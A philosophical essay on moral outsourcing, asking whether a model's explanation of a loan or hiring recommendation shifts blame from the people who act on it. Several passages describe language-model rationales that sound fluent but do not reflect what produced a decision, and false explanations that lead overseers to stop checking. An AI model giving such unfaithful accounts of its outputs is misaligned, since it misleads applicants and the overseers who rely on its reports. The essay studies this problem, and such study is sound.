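# Moral outsourcing: whether relying on a model's explanation shifts responsibility away from the people who act on it

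## What moral outsourcing means and what it would be to shift responsibility

Moral outsourcing means treating a machine, usually an artificial intelligence (AI) system, as responsible for a choice made by the people who built it, deployed it or acted on its output. The phrase is best known as a criticism of companies that blame their own products. It also applies to professionals who rely on a program's advice when they refuse a loan, treat a patient or stop a benefit payment. Such programs often give a reason with their advice. That reason may change how responsible the professional is, or only how responsible they feel and look.

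Suppose a loan officer receives an application for 5,000 euros over 48 months. The bank's model, a program that estimates from past loans how likely a borrower is to default, puts the risk at 70 per cent. This is above the bank's guideline of 25 per cent, so the officer's screen shows a recommendation to refuse, with three reasons: the length of the loan, the amount, and the applicant's small savings. The officer is allowed to overrule the recommendation, but she finds the reasons sensible and refuses an applicant who would have repaid in full.

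The officer is the decision-maker here, the bank is the deployer, and the company that built the model is the developer. Each can blame another. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) opens with a very similar case, in which a bank's lending team of one employee and one AI model has been rejecting qualified applicants from a legally protected group. The loan officer insists that she followed the workflow, the vendor says that the model only made a recommendation, and the compliance unit cannot identify a decisive act.

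### Where the phrase comes from

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who led work on responsible AI at Accenture, says in Signal's *Human intelligence at the core* (2023) that she coined "moral outsourcing" in a TEDx talk. The podcast Future Around & Find Out, which interviewed her in 2026, dates the term to eight years earlier, or about 2018. She argues that when people speak of an AI system as if it thinks, feels or decides, the decisions of engineers and product makers drop out of the discussion of who is liable. She says companies talk this way intentionally, to shift responsibility from themselves to "this alleged machine". Her example is face recognition, where even the engineers told her they did not really know what the system did. She answers that people program such systems to optimise for certain outcomes, and that when harm follows, the fault lies with "the person building it or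 driving it", as it does when a car hits a wall.

Her answer gives too little attention to the possibility that an engineer's ignorance is genuine. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that systems built by machine learning reach their goals without explicit instructions, which makes their outputs more uncertain than those of ordinary software. But genuine ignorance does not by itself free the engineer of responsibility, since someone chose to release a system whose behaviour nobody could fully predict.

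Chowdhury has also used the phrase more broadly. In SiliconANGLE's *Q&A* (2019), she applied it to technologists who each do a small part of a large project, feel "like a cog in a machine" and ask who they are to question it. SiliconANGLE's *Meet the social scientist ushering in an era of ethical responsibility* (2019), a report from the same interview, describes the idea as each person passing responsibility on to the whole. In this broader sense, the responsibility goes to a company or an industry, and no machine has to seem like an agent.

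The term seems to be older than her talk. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh used it in *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog that appears to date from about 2013. He meant his own practice, which he did not think wrong, of leaving a wide range of moral questions to people who were better informed than he was. He ran occasional "spot tests" on their reasoning to make sure he agreed with it, and he still held himself responsible when he took the default course. He worried that machines' strategies would become so unintuitive that spot tests would get harder, and that their rare failures could be more extreme than human ones. A model's explanation of its output looks like the material a spot test needs, but it serves that purpose only if it shows the reasoning that produced the output.

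### Builders who blame the product and decision-makers who lean on its advice

Malik (2023), in *Moral outsourcing from humans to machines*, shortens Chowdhury's idea to "blaming machines for human decisions". His main example is Randal Quran Reid, whom Georgia state police arrested in November 2022 on Louisiana warrants for two thefts in New Orleans. Reid had never been to Louisiana, but he spent six days in jail. The warrants cited "a credible source", which was a false face-recognition match. Malik traces the arrest through not only the people who created and trained the software but also those who deployed it, those who accepted the match without question, those who obtained the warrant and those who ignored Reid's protests.

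A company that says its algorithm made a mistake is talking about its own product, usually to outsiders and after the harm is done. Chowdhury now makes the same charge against executives who blame AI for layoffs or refused medical cover, which is close to what some philosophers call agency laundering. The loan officer, by contrast, chose neither the training data nor the 25 per cent guideline, and she may sincerely believe that the model predicts default better than she does. She also reads the model's reason before she acts, so it can affect what she knows and does. An explanation of one refusal can have little such effect on a builder who blames the product afterwards.

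*The Technology of Outrage* (2024) reports that more people in organisations are coming to be in the officer's position, affirming what programs recommend instead of making decisions based on their own expertise. The paper argues that they can then escape guilt and regret by "inaptly placing the moral burden on the program". It also notes that the prospect of regret makes people spend time on decisions with moral weight. If that is right, an officer who no longer expects to feel regret may check less carefully, causing harm before any question of blame arises. Susienka goes further in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, arguing that when judges, doctors and others whose role obliges them to decide hand the decision to an AI system, this risks degrading the dignity of both sides, even if the system consistently reaches the same conclusions as human experts. On her view, an applicant with a right to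 the officer's own judgement could have a complaint even about a correct refusal.

### Kinds of responsibility

Saying that the officer "is responsible" for the refusal can mean several things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart classified these meanings in the 1960s, and most later lists, including the one by Porter and colleagues, derive from his.

Causal responsibility is the simplest kind. The officer's refusal, for example, was a cause of the applicant not getting a loan. Porter and colleagues suggest a test known in law as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were together enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without it. The model's score, the bank's guideline and the officer's refusal all meet this test. A mistyped savings figure could also meet it, so calling something causally responsible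 is not in itself a criticism.

Role responsibility is the set of tasks and duties that come with a position. The officer has a duty to assess applications fairly, and the bank has a duty to choose a sound model and train its staff. In Porter and colleagues' account, the model can have a task but no moral or legal duties. They also ask whether a duty is clear, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A bank fails that test if it tells its officer to check every recommendation and also to close sixty files a day, whether or not anything later goes wrong.

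Answerability means being someone whom others can rightly ask for reasons. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (Duff, 2009) gives an example in which you come home to find your car dented, and I tell you that I drove into it. You should not blame me yet, but you may expect an explanation and criticise me if I walk off without giving one. If I swerved to avoid a small boy, I have a good answer, though in giving it I still accept that I did the damage. If I had swerved to avoid a snail, you could believe me and still blame me.

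Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, describes two ways a person can answer for an act. They can justify it by showing that there was good enough reason for it, or excuse it by showing good reason for the state of mind that led to it. Someone who says only that the wind blew them sideways has done neither, and has described themselves as an object that something moved. The loan officer could give any of these replies. "I compared the three reasons with your bank statements and they held up" is an attempt to justify the decision. "I had good grounds to trust the system, and the trust misled me" is closer to an excuse. "The system decided" resembles the report about the wind, and it is false here because she could have overruled the recommendation.

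Blameworthiness means deserving blame, whether or not anyone gives it. Philosophers usually require two conditions. The control condition is that the person could have acted otherwise in response to reasons, and the epistemic condition is that the person knew, or was in a position to know, what they were doing. In Duff's example, a person who breaks a valuable vase is not to blame if a running child knocked them into it, because they lacked control, or if someone had just put the vase behind a door that the person then opened, because they lacked knowledge. Porter and colleagues add that a person who deserves blame must also have fallen short of a duty or of a general standard of care.

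Liability is a legal matter and falls on the party who must bear the cost or the penalty. Duff uses the word for both blame and conviction, which suits his comparison of the two but obscures a difference that matters in the loan example. A court may order the bank to pay for its employee's wrong even though the bank's directors did nothing blameworthy. *What's my role?* (2024) observes that a party can bear such vicarious responsibility without having contributed to the harm. Porter and colleagues' claim that causation is a necessary condition of liability therefore holds for the party who did the wrong, but not always for the party who pays.

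A person can therefore bear some kinds of responsibility for a refusal without bearing others. Suppose the savings figure was wrong because of a clerical error that nobody at the branch could have seen. The officer doesn't deserve blame, but she helped to cause the refusal and must answer to the applicant for it. As Duff notes, in moral life we have to answer even for harm we do by innocent accident. If instead the figure looked odd to her and she let it pass because the list read well, she deserves some blame, though she may still not be personally liable in law.

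### Four questions about the officer

The officer's responsibility can mean what she deserves, what she feels, what other people attribute to her, or what the law imposes on her, and each requires different evidence. Arguments about control, knowledge and duty bear on what she deserves. People's ratings of their own responsibility measure the feeling, and ratings by onlookers or mock jurors measure attribution. Statutes and judgments are the evidence for legal liability. A bank may also discipline her under its internal rules. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* argues for keeping such rule-governed systems separate from everyday praise and blame, because an organisation can have good moral reasons to adopt them that do not depend on who deserves what.

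Surveys can blur these questions if they ask only who is "responsible". In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, a study of advice on bail, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) avoided this by giving participants separate statements for eight notions of responsibility. Three of these statements were that the adviser should justify the advice, that the adviser had the authority to prevent further offences, and that the adviser should compensate those harmed. A person can consistently agree that the adviser should justify the advice but reject the claim that the adviser should pay compensation.

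What counts as shifting responsibility also depends on the question. An explanation changes what the officer deserves if it changes her control, her knowledge or her duties. It can increase her blame as well as reduce it, since a reason she could easily have checked may leave her with less excuse than a score alone would. Any blame she no longer deserves may fall on the bank or the developer, or on nobody, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act otherwise. If that is right, blame cannot fall on the model. The officer can still feel that the model made the decision, and the applicant can still blame it, whether or not it deserves blame.

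### Kinds of explanation

In this field, an explanation is whatever a system gives as the reason for its output. Here are four kinds, each with an invented example for the same refused loan.

| Kind | Sample |
|---|---|
| Rule of a transparent model | "Refuse if the term exceeds 36 months and savings are under 1,000 euros." |
| Post-hoc list of factors | "Length of loan +30 points, amount +14, savings +10, credit history −4." |
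| Counterfactual | "With a term of 18 months, the model would have recommended approval." |
| Written rationale from a language model | "We refused mainly because longer loans carry a higher risk of default." |

A transparent model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, so the rule that produces a decision also explains it. Banks often prefer more complex models. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), large combinations of decision trees now lead the credit benchmarks, and institutions are unwilling to give up that lead over simpler models. They usually fit the most accurate model and explain it afterwards.

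A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate step produces after the model's output. The most common techniques, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a particular prediction. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that average and the applicant's score among the inputs. If the average risk is 20 per cent, adding the contributions in the sample gives the applicant's score: 20 + 30 + 14 + 10 − 4 = 70 per cent. The list describes the model's arithmetic and does not establish that long loans cause people to default.

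A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) discuss how counterfactuals can help people understand a decision, contest it or change future ones. A refused loan application can have several true counterfactuals, one of which might be that the lender would have approved a smaller loan. The applicant usually sees only the one that somebody selected.

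The written rationale is the newest kind. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) distinguishes between using a language model to put a given list of factors into words and having it infer the factors itself, and recommends only the first use. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives an example of that use, a letter written by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 for an applicant in German Credit, a standard research dataset. The applicant's 70 per cent risk and the 25 per cent threshold are the same as in the loan case. The letter gives the length of the loan as the main factor, adds that the credit history "actually worked in your favor", and suggests a term closer to 18 months. The paper scores the letter as fully faithful because it matches the SHAP list and the predicted probability. Usually, an explanation is called faithful only if it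 names what in fact produced the output, and a letter that matches the SHAP list won't do that if the list is wrong about the model.

In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), by contrast, a single language model both decides on the loan and writes to the applicant. Its instructions call for a polite, encouraging tone and doable steps for next time. A message can meet all of these requirements and still have little to do with why the model refused the loan. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that fluency makes an ungrounded rationale more persuasive than the correct one, which would be especially dangerous for an officer who treats the text as her spot test.

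The officer is what engineers and regulators call a human in the loop, a person who must approve a model's output or can change it before it takes effect. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, give two purposes for human oversight in safety-critical work: to reduce risk and to ensure responsibility if something goes wrong. Being in the loop does not guarantee much control. In their experiment, an AI system narrowed the overseer's choices to six, four, two or one. An overseer with one option is still in the loop but has very little left to decide.

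## The argument that an explanation makes the decision-maker responsible

The loan officer could have overruled the recommendation on her screen, so we can at least consider blaming her. The philosophical debate about AI and blame began with machines that nobody is in a position to overrule. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary division of blame between those who make a machine and those who use it. The manufacturer hands control to the operator by making clear, in a manual or through common understanding, what the machine will do. If you burn down your house with a candle that works normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

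Machines that learn upset this division. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system in an office tower that keeps adapting to the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control how the system would behave after adapting. Matthias argues that such errors are unavoidable in a machine that learns by trial and error. He also argues that nobody has enough control over the machine to be justly held responsible for them, a problem he named the responsibility gap.

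Part of his case does not apply to a credit model that stops learning before the bank installs it, because the model doesn't rewrite its own rules. Another part still applies if the model is a neural network, because people cannot directly interpret the numerical weights that store what it has learned and can only infer its behaviour by testing it.

Matthias relies on the two usual conditions for blame, control and knowledge. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. John seems to be directly to blame only if he is aware of what he is doing (he might think the button is a light switch), its moral significance, its likely consequences and an alternative. Philosophers dispute the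 details of all four. *Artificial intelligence in health care* adds that people are not excused if they lost control through recklessness or were ignorant through negligence.

In a footnote, Matthias dismissed the idea of having a human expert confirm each output. His example was a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, which rules out a human check by assumption. Banks and personnel departments do have staff who can check outputs, so the question for them is what a checker needs in order to be responsible.

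### From the gap to the explanation

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, answer that the checker often needs an explanation. Their argument has four premises:

1. When a high-stakes decision goes morally wrong, it is desirable that someone can properly bear the blame.
2. If a system decides alone, often nobody can. A person should therefore make the final decision, with the system as an adviser.
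3. That person is blameworthy only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, under the descriptions that matter morally.
4. Without an explanation of the system's advice, she is often not in that position.

Baum and colleagues give the example of Herbert, a human resources manager, and April, a Black woman who has applied for a management post. If Herbert can deserve blame for discriminating, he has a motive to decide with care. Unlike the victim of a natural disaster, April also seems entitled to be angry with someone and to demand an apology. Baum and colleagues concede that a person who is merely answerable might give April some of what she is owed by admitting the discrimination and regretting it. The point about motives is also open to doubt, since a fine would give the company a reason to take care even if nobody deserved blame.

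For the second premise, suppose that the company let a system screen applicants by itself. Nobody would then have decided about April, so people could be blamed only for an earlier choice, such as designing the system or buying it. Baum and colleagues doubt that people could often be blamed for such a choice. So many people contribute to such a system that it is hard to say who was at fault. Even a thoroughly tested system can go wrong when the features of an application combine in an unusual way, and perhaps nobody could have foreseen the error. The system might also be the least biased one that anyone could have built, in which case its makers did nothing wrong.

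The third premise relies on the idea that a single act has many true descriptions. Someone flips a switch to turn on a light and, through a fault nobody could have foreseen, electrocutes a neighbour. She knows she is flipping a switch but not that she is electrocuting anyone. She may be responsible for the act described as flipping a switch, but not for the same act described as electrocuting a neighbour.

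Herbert's case applies this to advice from a machine. The system is biased against Black women and recommends excluding April for that reason. Because the system is accredited, Herbert has good reason to think it is unbiased, and he follows the recommendation. He knows that he is rejecting April but is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not to blame for the discrimination or for his ignorance of it.

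If Herbert has an explanation showing that April's race and gender counted against her, he can know that following the system's advice is discrimination. The bias may also work through proxies, facts that seem neutral but correlate with race. For example, the explanation might list April's university, hobbies and postcode as decisive. Herbert may notice that the university is historically Black and that the postcode belongs to a mostly Black neighbourhood, and he can check how the system rated candidates with otherwise similar profiles.

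If the argument is sound, a good explanation leaves Herbert with less of an excuse than a recommendation alone does. An employer that added explanations to shield its staff from blame would expose them to more of it, although staff who used the explanations well would also do fewer blameworthy things.

The argument requires Herbert to know little. In the proxy example, he cannot be sure that a postcode is standing in for race, but for Baum and colleagues it is enough that he can know the decision may very well be discriminatory. This makes it harder to excuse Herbert when he has no explanation, because a hiring manager today can hardly be unaware that ranking systems are sometimes biased. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alexander Guerrero holds that a person who admits that an act might well be wrong can be blameworthy for going ahead, even if their uncertainty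 is innocent.

One reply is that a general warning applies equally to every recommendation, while the postcode gives Herbert a reason to doubt this one. I think this reply works only if checking takes a lot of time or effort. If Herbert could have read April's file himself in ten minutes, the known risk of discrimination was already a good reason to do so.

### When Herbert and the system disagree

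Baum and colleagues also describe a version in which Herbert has read the top ten applications independently and put April among the best three. She has more relevant work experience than most, great grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and experience abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive. The system leaves her out of its top three and gives no reason.

The system may be biased, or it may have detected something that Herbert missed, such as that applicants with this combination of strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs. He cannot tell which, so his choice is arbitrary. He doesn't know whether he would wrong April by dropping her or harm his company by keeping her. Even if he wanted to damage the company by hiring badly, he would not know which to do.

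Someone might object that such disagreements are rare. Baum and colleagues reply that the system's advice is pointless if Herbert agrees with it or has conclusive reasons of his own. When he disagrees and his reasons are not conclusive, they argue, unexplained advice undermines the responsibility he was there to bear.

The first half of this dilemma is too strong. Agreement can give Herbert justified confidence in a close decision, and an unexplained disagreement can prompt him to reread a file he read too quickly. The second half is more persuasive, because after rereading the file he may still have no way to tell whose judgement is better.

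To settle the matter, Herbert needs to know why he and the system disagree. They may have different facts, such as how long April has worked, or they may have the same facts and treat them differently. In another of the paper's examples, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system gives no credit for the degree and also counts the bribe against April as a sign of poor moral integrity. Herbert, in this version a man of low moral character, discounts the degree too but thinks a rich and well-connected family would be an asset. If he reads only that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe, he cannot tell whether the bribe cancelled the value of the degree, counted against her in its own right, or did both.

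For this reason, Baum and colleagues prefer what they call reason explanations. These give the most important information that contributed to a recommendation, the role each piece played and how much it counted. They accept that a neural network may contain no reasoning people could follow, so they suggest building a simpler system that gives much the same recommendations for similar inputs, as LIME does. The simpler system can agree with the network about nearly every applicant and still be wrong about why the network rejected April.

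Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, uses the same characters to discuss a different problem, that reasons may not favour a single option even after they are weighed. Even with a perfect explanation, Herbert might find no answer to whether April's experience outweighs the risk that she leaves. This weakens the promise that explanations will resolve disagreements. It weakens the argument about blame less, since Herbert would know what he was choosing between and could rule out bias as the source of the advice.

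### Four versions of Herbert's screen

A useful test of the argument is to change only what Herbert sees. Suppose that in every version the system marks April down for her university and postcode, which correlate with race. Herbert trusts the accreditation and rejects her without realising that he is discriminating.

| What Herbert sees | Can he know that he is discriminating? | Is his ignorance excused? |
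|---|---|---|
| No explanation: "Not recommended." | No | Yes, if he had good grounds for trust and no easy way to check |
| True and readable: "Main factors: university, postcode." | Yes, or at least that he may be | No, if he knows that such systems can be biased |
| True but unreadable: a chart of 300 coded features and their weights | No | Only if he could not have got help in reading it |
| Plausible but false: "Applicants with this profile tend to leave within a year." | No | Yes, unless he had reason to doubt the explanation |

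Whether the readable explanation makes Herbert responsible depends on what he already knows. If nobody has told him that models can discriminate through proxies, he may not find a university and a postcode suspicious. Baum and colleagues say that he may then not be responsible for the discrimination, and that the blame may fall on whoever failed to make him competent for the job.

Herbert does not, however, need proof that the explanation is accurate to be responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Gideon Rosen's example of a man called Dorfman, who poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar in its place. Dorfman has too little evidence to know that the powder is arsenic, but this does not make him less blameworthy. Similarly, if Herbert correctly believes that race lowered April's ranking and rejects her anyway, he cannot defend himself by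 pointing out that such explanations are often unreliable.

An explanation that Herbert cannot read does not let him know anything about April's treatment. It differs from having no explanation only in that he knows he has been given an answer he does not understand. If a nearby colleague could have interpreted the chart, Herbert should have asked. If nobody in the company could, the chart gives him no more knowledge than a blank screen, even though the company can record that it provided an explanation.

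The plausible but false reason is the hardest case, because innocent mistakes about facts normally excuse the people who make them. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, give the example of someone who fills a friend's car with gin, mistakenly believing that the can contains petrol. Herbert's position is similar, except that he also had an explanation supporting his mistaken belief. He reasonably believed that April's profile predicted an early departure, so he did not know that he was discriminating.

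Yet he looks much better informed than the Herbert who saw no reason. If April asks why he rejected her, he can sincerely give a clear business reason, but that reason isn't what produced the ranking. If he had seen a recommendation and no reason, he would have been aware that he didn't know why the system had marked her down, and he might have opened her file. With the false reason, he treats the rejection as justified and checks no further. In the disagreement case, the false reason could even persuade him to drop a candidate he had judged correctly.

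Baum and colleagues reach the right verdict on blame here, because they require the information that actually contributed and explicitly exclude confabulations. But Herbert cannot apply this requirement himself. True and false reasons can look the same on his screen, so he may be unable to tell whether he has met the epistemic condition. Whether his trust was reasonable depends partly on how often such explanations are false, which has to be measured.

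A false explanation can also make Herbert responsible for one wrong while excusing him for another. Once he rejects April because he thinks she will leave, that reason is his own, and he is responsible for rejecting her for it. If he has never before turned down a strong candidate for being likely to get better offers, he may deserve blame for accepting a poor reason, whatever produced the ranking.

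### Culpable ignorance and indirect responsibility

Several of these verdicts depend on whether Herbert's ignorance is his own fault. Suppose the company sent him a report on the system's known biases and he never opened it. Holly Smith calls such an omission a "benighting act", one that leaves a person ignorant of what they later do wrong. Herbert would be directly to blame for ignoring the report and, because of that failure, indirectly to blame for discriminating against April.

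Philosophers disagree about how aware Herbert must have been that he was doing wrong to be blamed for ignoring the report. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, whose arguments the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, hold that a person is to blame only if the blame traces back to something they did while fully aware that it was wrong. If it never occurred to Herbert that he ought to read the report, he is to blame for ignoring it only if his ignorance resulted from an earlier wrong that he committed knowingly. Ignorant wrongdoing may rarely begin that way, so their view would excuse many people we ordinarily blame.

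William FitzPatrick thinks ignorance can be culpable without any such moment if it results from vices such as laziness, overconfidence or incuriosity and the person could reasonably have been expected to do better. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy objects that the stricter view depends on too narrow an idea of control, and proposes one based on people's capacities.

How much an explanation can weaken Herbert's excuse depends on which of these views is right. On the strict view, an accurate explanation that he never reads adds nothing to his blame unless he knowingly ignored it. On the more ordinary views, he can lose his excuse as soon as he has a fair chance to read an accurate and readable explanation. Baum and colleagues ask what Herbert is in a position to know, which fits the ordinary views much better. Someone who accepts the strict view will think their argument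 makes too many people blameworthy.

People who never saw April's application can also be indirectly responsible. A director who buys the system without asking for a bias test is to blame for that choice, and indirectly for the discrimination that follows, if a test would probably have revealed the problem. Matthias likewise allows that a manufacturer could be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly warning of their dangers. But people are to blame in this way only for trouble they could have foreseen. If the director commissioned a good test and it found nothing, she is in much the same position as the Herbert who trusted the accreditation.

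April can still demand an answer when everyone has an excuse, as the loan applicant could after a clerical error. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, draws on work by Maximilian Kiener to explain why: people who help cause a harm they were obliged to prevent must answer for it, even if they are not to blame. Herbert is obliged not to discriminate, so by the same reasoning he must answer to April whichever screen he saw. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, treats the needs of people like April as a reason in itself for explainability, since people affected by a decision may demand reasons for it. If Herbert saw only "Not recommended", he has no reasons to give her.

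### Track records, time pressure and developers

If the system has been right much more often than Herbert, he seems to have a good reason to follow it without knowing why it disagrees with him. Baum and colleagues concede that this mitigates the problem in some situations, but reply that the two will often have equally good or bad records, and that success in a task like hiring is hard to establish. A company rarely learns how the candidates it rejected would have done. Matthias had already dismissed statistics as an answer to questions of responsibility, because even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, that does not rule out error.

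A system's good record can help Herbert decide whether to trust its judgement or his own when they disagree, but it can't show him that he is discriminating. A system that is right about 95 per cent of applicants may still make most of its mistakes about Black women, and Herbert could follow it with a clear conscience while wronging the women it misjudges.

Baum and colleagues accept that time pressure limits their argument. A person in a self-driving car may have no time to take over, let alone read a reason. If such cars prove clearly safer than human drivers, they think it may be permissible to leave a responsibility gap open. They say the same about very low-stakes decisions, such as film recommendations, but reject the exception for autonomous weapons. They expect few cases to qualify, which may be optimistic for office work, where the employer decides how long each file gets and can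 create the time pressure itself.

The argument may also seem to let developers off too easily, since Baum and colleagues look for someone to blame among the people who use the developers' product. They answer that a well-informed person in the loop is one good way to secure responsibility, and that they do not rule out other ways. Companies may also bear indirect blame if they could and should have done more, and the law could make them pay even when nobody there deserves blame.

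This answers the charge of inconsistency but leaves a worry about what Baum and colleagues emphasize. They see one advantage of a human in the loop in how easily she can be identified as a candidate for direct responsibility when many people have contributed to a harm. But she is just as easy to identify when her explanation was false or unreadable, and by their own argument she is not to blame in those cases. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* instead proposes that clinicians, medical institutions, programmers and their parent companies should all share responsibility.

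### Accuracy in place of explanation

The most direct challenge comes from medicine, where many writers hold that responsible use of a system requires accuracy, not explanation. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus and no trend over time. Alex John London, the best-known opponent of requiring explanations, argues that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work, and that preferring a less accurate model because people can understand it exposes patients to missed diagnoses and needless tests. Others on his side point to common drugs, such as acetaminophen and many antidepressants, whose mechanisms are partly or wholly unclear.

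Critics say the comparison with drugs fails because a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which factors she weighed and can decide against it if her patient differs from the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can do much the same with an opaque model by comparing her patient with the people in its training data. This is a good reply if the developer publishes the make-up of the data and the doctor would think to look for the relevant difference. Herbert could use the same method, but it would not show him that the system counted April's postcode against her.

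Maya Krishnan argues that people can detect discriminatory bias from the distribution of a system's outputs, without an explanation of any single one. A company could run such a check, but Herbert could not, because he has only one application in front of him. Under her proposal, the company would therefore be the one able to find out about bias, and it would be indirectly responsible if it failed to look. Baum and colleagues think such checks will miss some cases, because developers often have no data on protected characteristics such as sexual orientation and because overall statistics can hide a bias.

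Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, challenges the accuracy view by its own standard, which is results. He argues that a more accurate system improves decisions only if people use it well. He cites a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate, and they spent less time and effort on the task.

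The result is evidence against the assumption that better advice produces better decisions. It does not show that explanations would have made the recruiters more careful, and Buijsman accepts that the explanations now available usually fall short of what his argument requires. He proposes giving opaque systems a supporting role, so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to the system's output. Herbert would then need reasons for rejecting April other than the system's low ranking of her.

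The two sides disagree less about blame than they seem to. On either view, a doctor has an excuse if she follows a well-tested system on good evidence and harms a patient because it was wrong in that case. London is concerned about the patient whom a less accurate model would have failed, while Baum and colleagues regard the lack of anyone to blame as a loss in itself. Baum and colleagues accept that loss when an automated system is much safer than a person, as with the self-driving car, so the remaining dispute is about how much accuracy is worth giving up to have someone who can properly bear the blame.

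Philosophical argument can establish the conditions under which Herbert would deserve blame, and that a reason on his screen meets them only if it is true and he can understand it. Finding out how many people in his job ever receive such a reason, and how many of them read it before they decide, requires data.

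## Arguments that a model cannot take over responsibility, and that explanations can hide who has it

Suppose the loan officer takes advice from a person instead of a model. The bank's credit analyst tells her that an applicant has missed payments at two other banks, and she refuses the loan. When the applicant asks how she knows, she can reasonably reply, "Our analyst told me, so ask him." She keeps her belief, but the analyst has to defend it. Philosophers of testimony, who study how people gain knowledge from what others tell them, call this passing the epistemic buck.

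Benjamin McMyler argues in *The epistemic significance of address* (2013) that only the person a speaker addresses may leave it to the speaker to defend the belief. A cashier who overheard the analyst could believe him too, but she would have to defend the belief herself. Boyd (2022), in *Testimonial Epistemic Rights in Online Spaces*, adds that many theories also give the hearer a right to complain to the speaker if the testimony turns out to be false.

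According to Hinchman's review of McMyler's book *Testimony, Trust, and Authority*, McMyler bases the hearer's right to refer challenges back to the speaker on a relationship between them. The speaker assumes responsibility for the claim, and the hearer acknowledges this by trusting him. McMyler concludes that a liar gives the hearer no such right, because he only pretends to assume responsibility. Hinchman finds this implausible, because a liar is still obligated to defend his claim, even if he cannot or will not.

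Hearers have obligations too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionist theories hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable before believing him. On this view, the officer cannot simply take the word of an analyst she knows nothing about.

### Defending a belief and deserving blame for an act

The applicant can complain about the officer's refusal as well as the belief behind it. Suppose the analyst was right about the missed payments, but they happened fifteen years ago and the bank requires officers to ignore anything older than six years. The officer was then wrong to refuse the applicant, even though the analyst can defend everything he said.

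If the analyst was mistaken, the officer may have an excuse, but passing the buck to him does not give her one. Suppose he sincerely vouches for the missed payments, although everyone at the branch knows that he mixes up files. She can send the applicant to him to defend the claim, but she is still to blame for relying on him. Now suppose she adds up the applicant's debts on a good calculator, which drops a digit for the first time in years. She has an excellent excuse, even though nobody told her the total and there is nobody she can send the applicant to.

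In both cases, whether she is to blame depends on whether her ignorance was innocent, which is the epistemic condition again. Although an adviser can take over the work of defending a claim, he cannot make her innocent by offering to take the blame. So even if a model could do everything a human adviser does, relying on it would not by itself relieve her of blame for the refusal.

### Whether a model can answer for its output

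Henderson's *There is no oracle* describes a CNN commentator who posted a screenshot of ChatGPT's list of presidents who had pardoned close relatives. The list was false, and when people challenged her she replied, "Take it up with ChatGPT." Anyone could have asked ChatGPT about the error, and it might well have produced a defence of the list or an apology for it. An apology normally involves taking responsibility, however, and *Chatbot apologies*, by Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, points out that chatbots routinely produce text in the form of an apology although there are reasons to doubt that they are the kind of agent that can apologise.

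In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that a model cannot take responsibility at all. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an act that makes the speaker responsible for defending the claim and behaving consistently with it. Brandom's example is a two-year-old who walks into a room, announces that the house is on fire, and makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run. The child has said the sentence without understanding what a person who asserts it is committed to.

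Sparrow and Flenady then add the widely held premise that nobody can properly hold a machine responsible for what it does. If asserting something requires that one can be held responsible for it, a machine cannot assert anything, and its output is not testimony. They defend the premise on the contentious ground that we could never distinguish real remorse from an imitation in something without an expressive face and body. But their argument works equally well with any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents.

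The same difficulty affects explanations. Rigley (2022), in *Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence*, summarises Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs's argument that a machine asked why it did something can give at best a causal history. "Length of loan +30 points" is a causal history of a risk score. To justify turning this applicant away, someone has to maintain that the length of the loan was a good enough reason, and be open to criticism if it was not.

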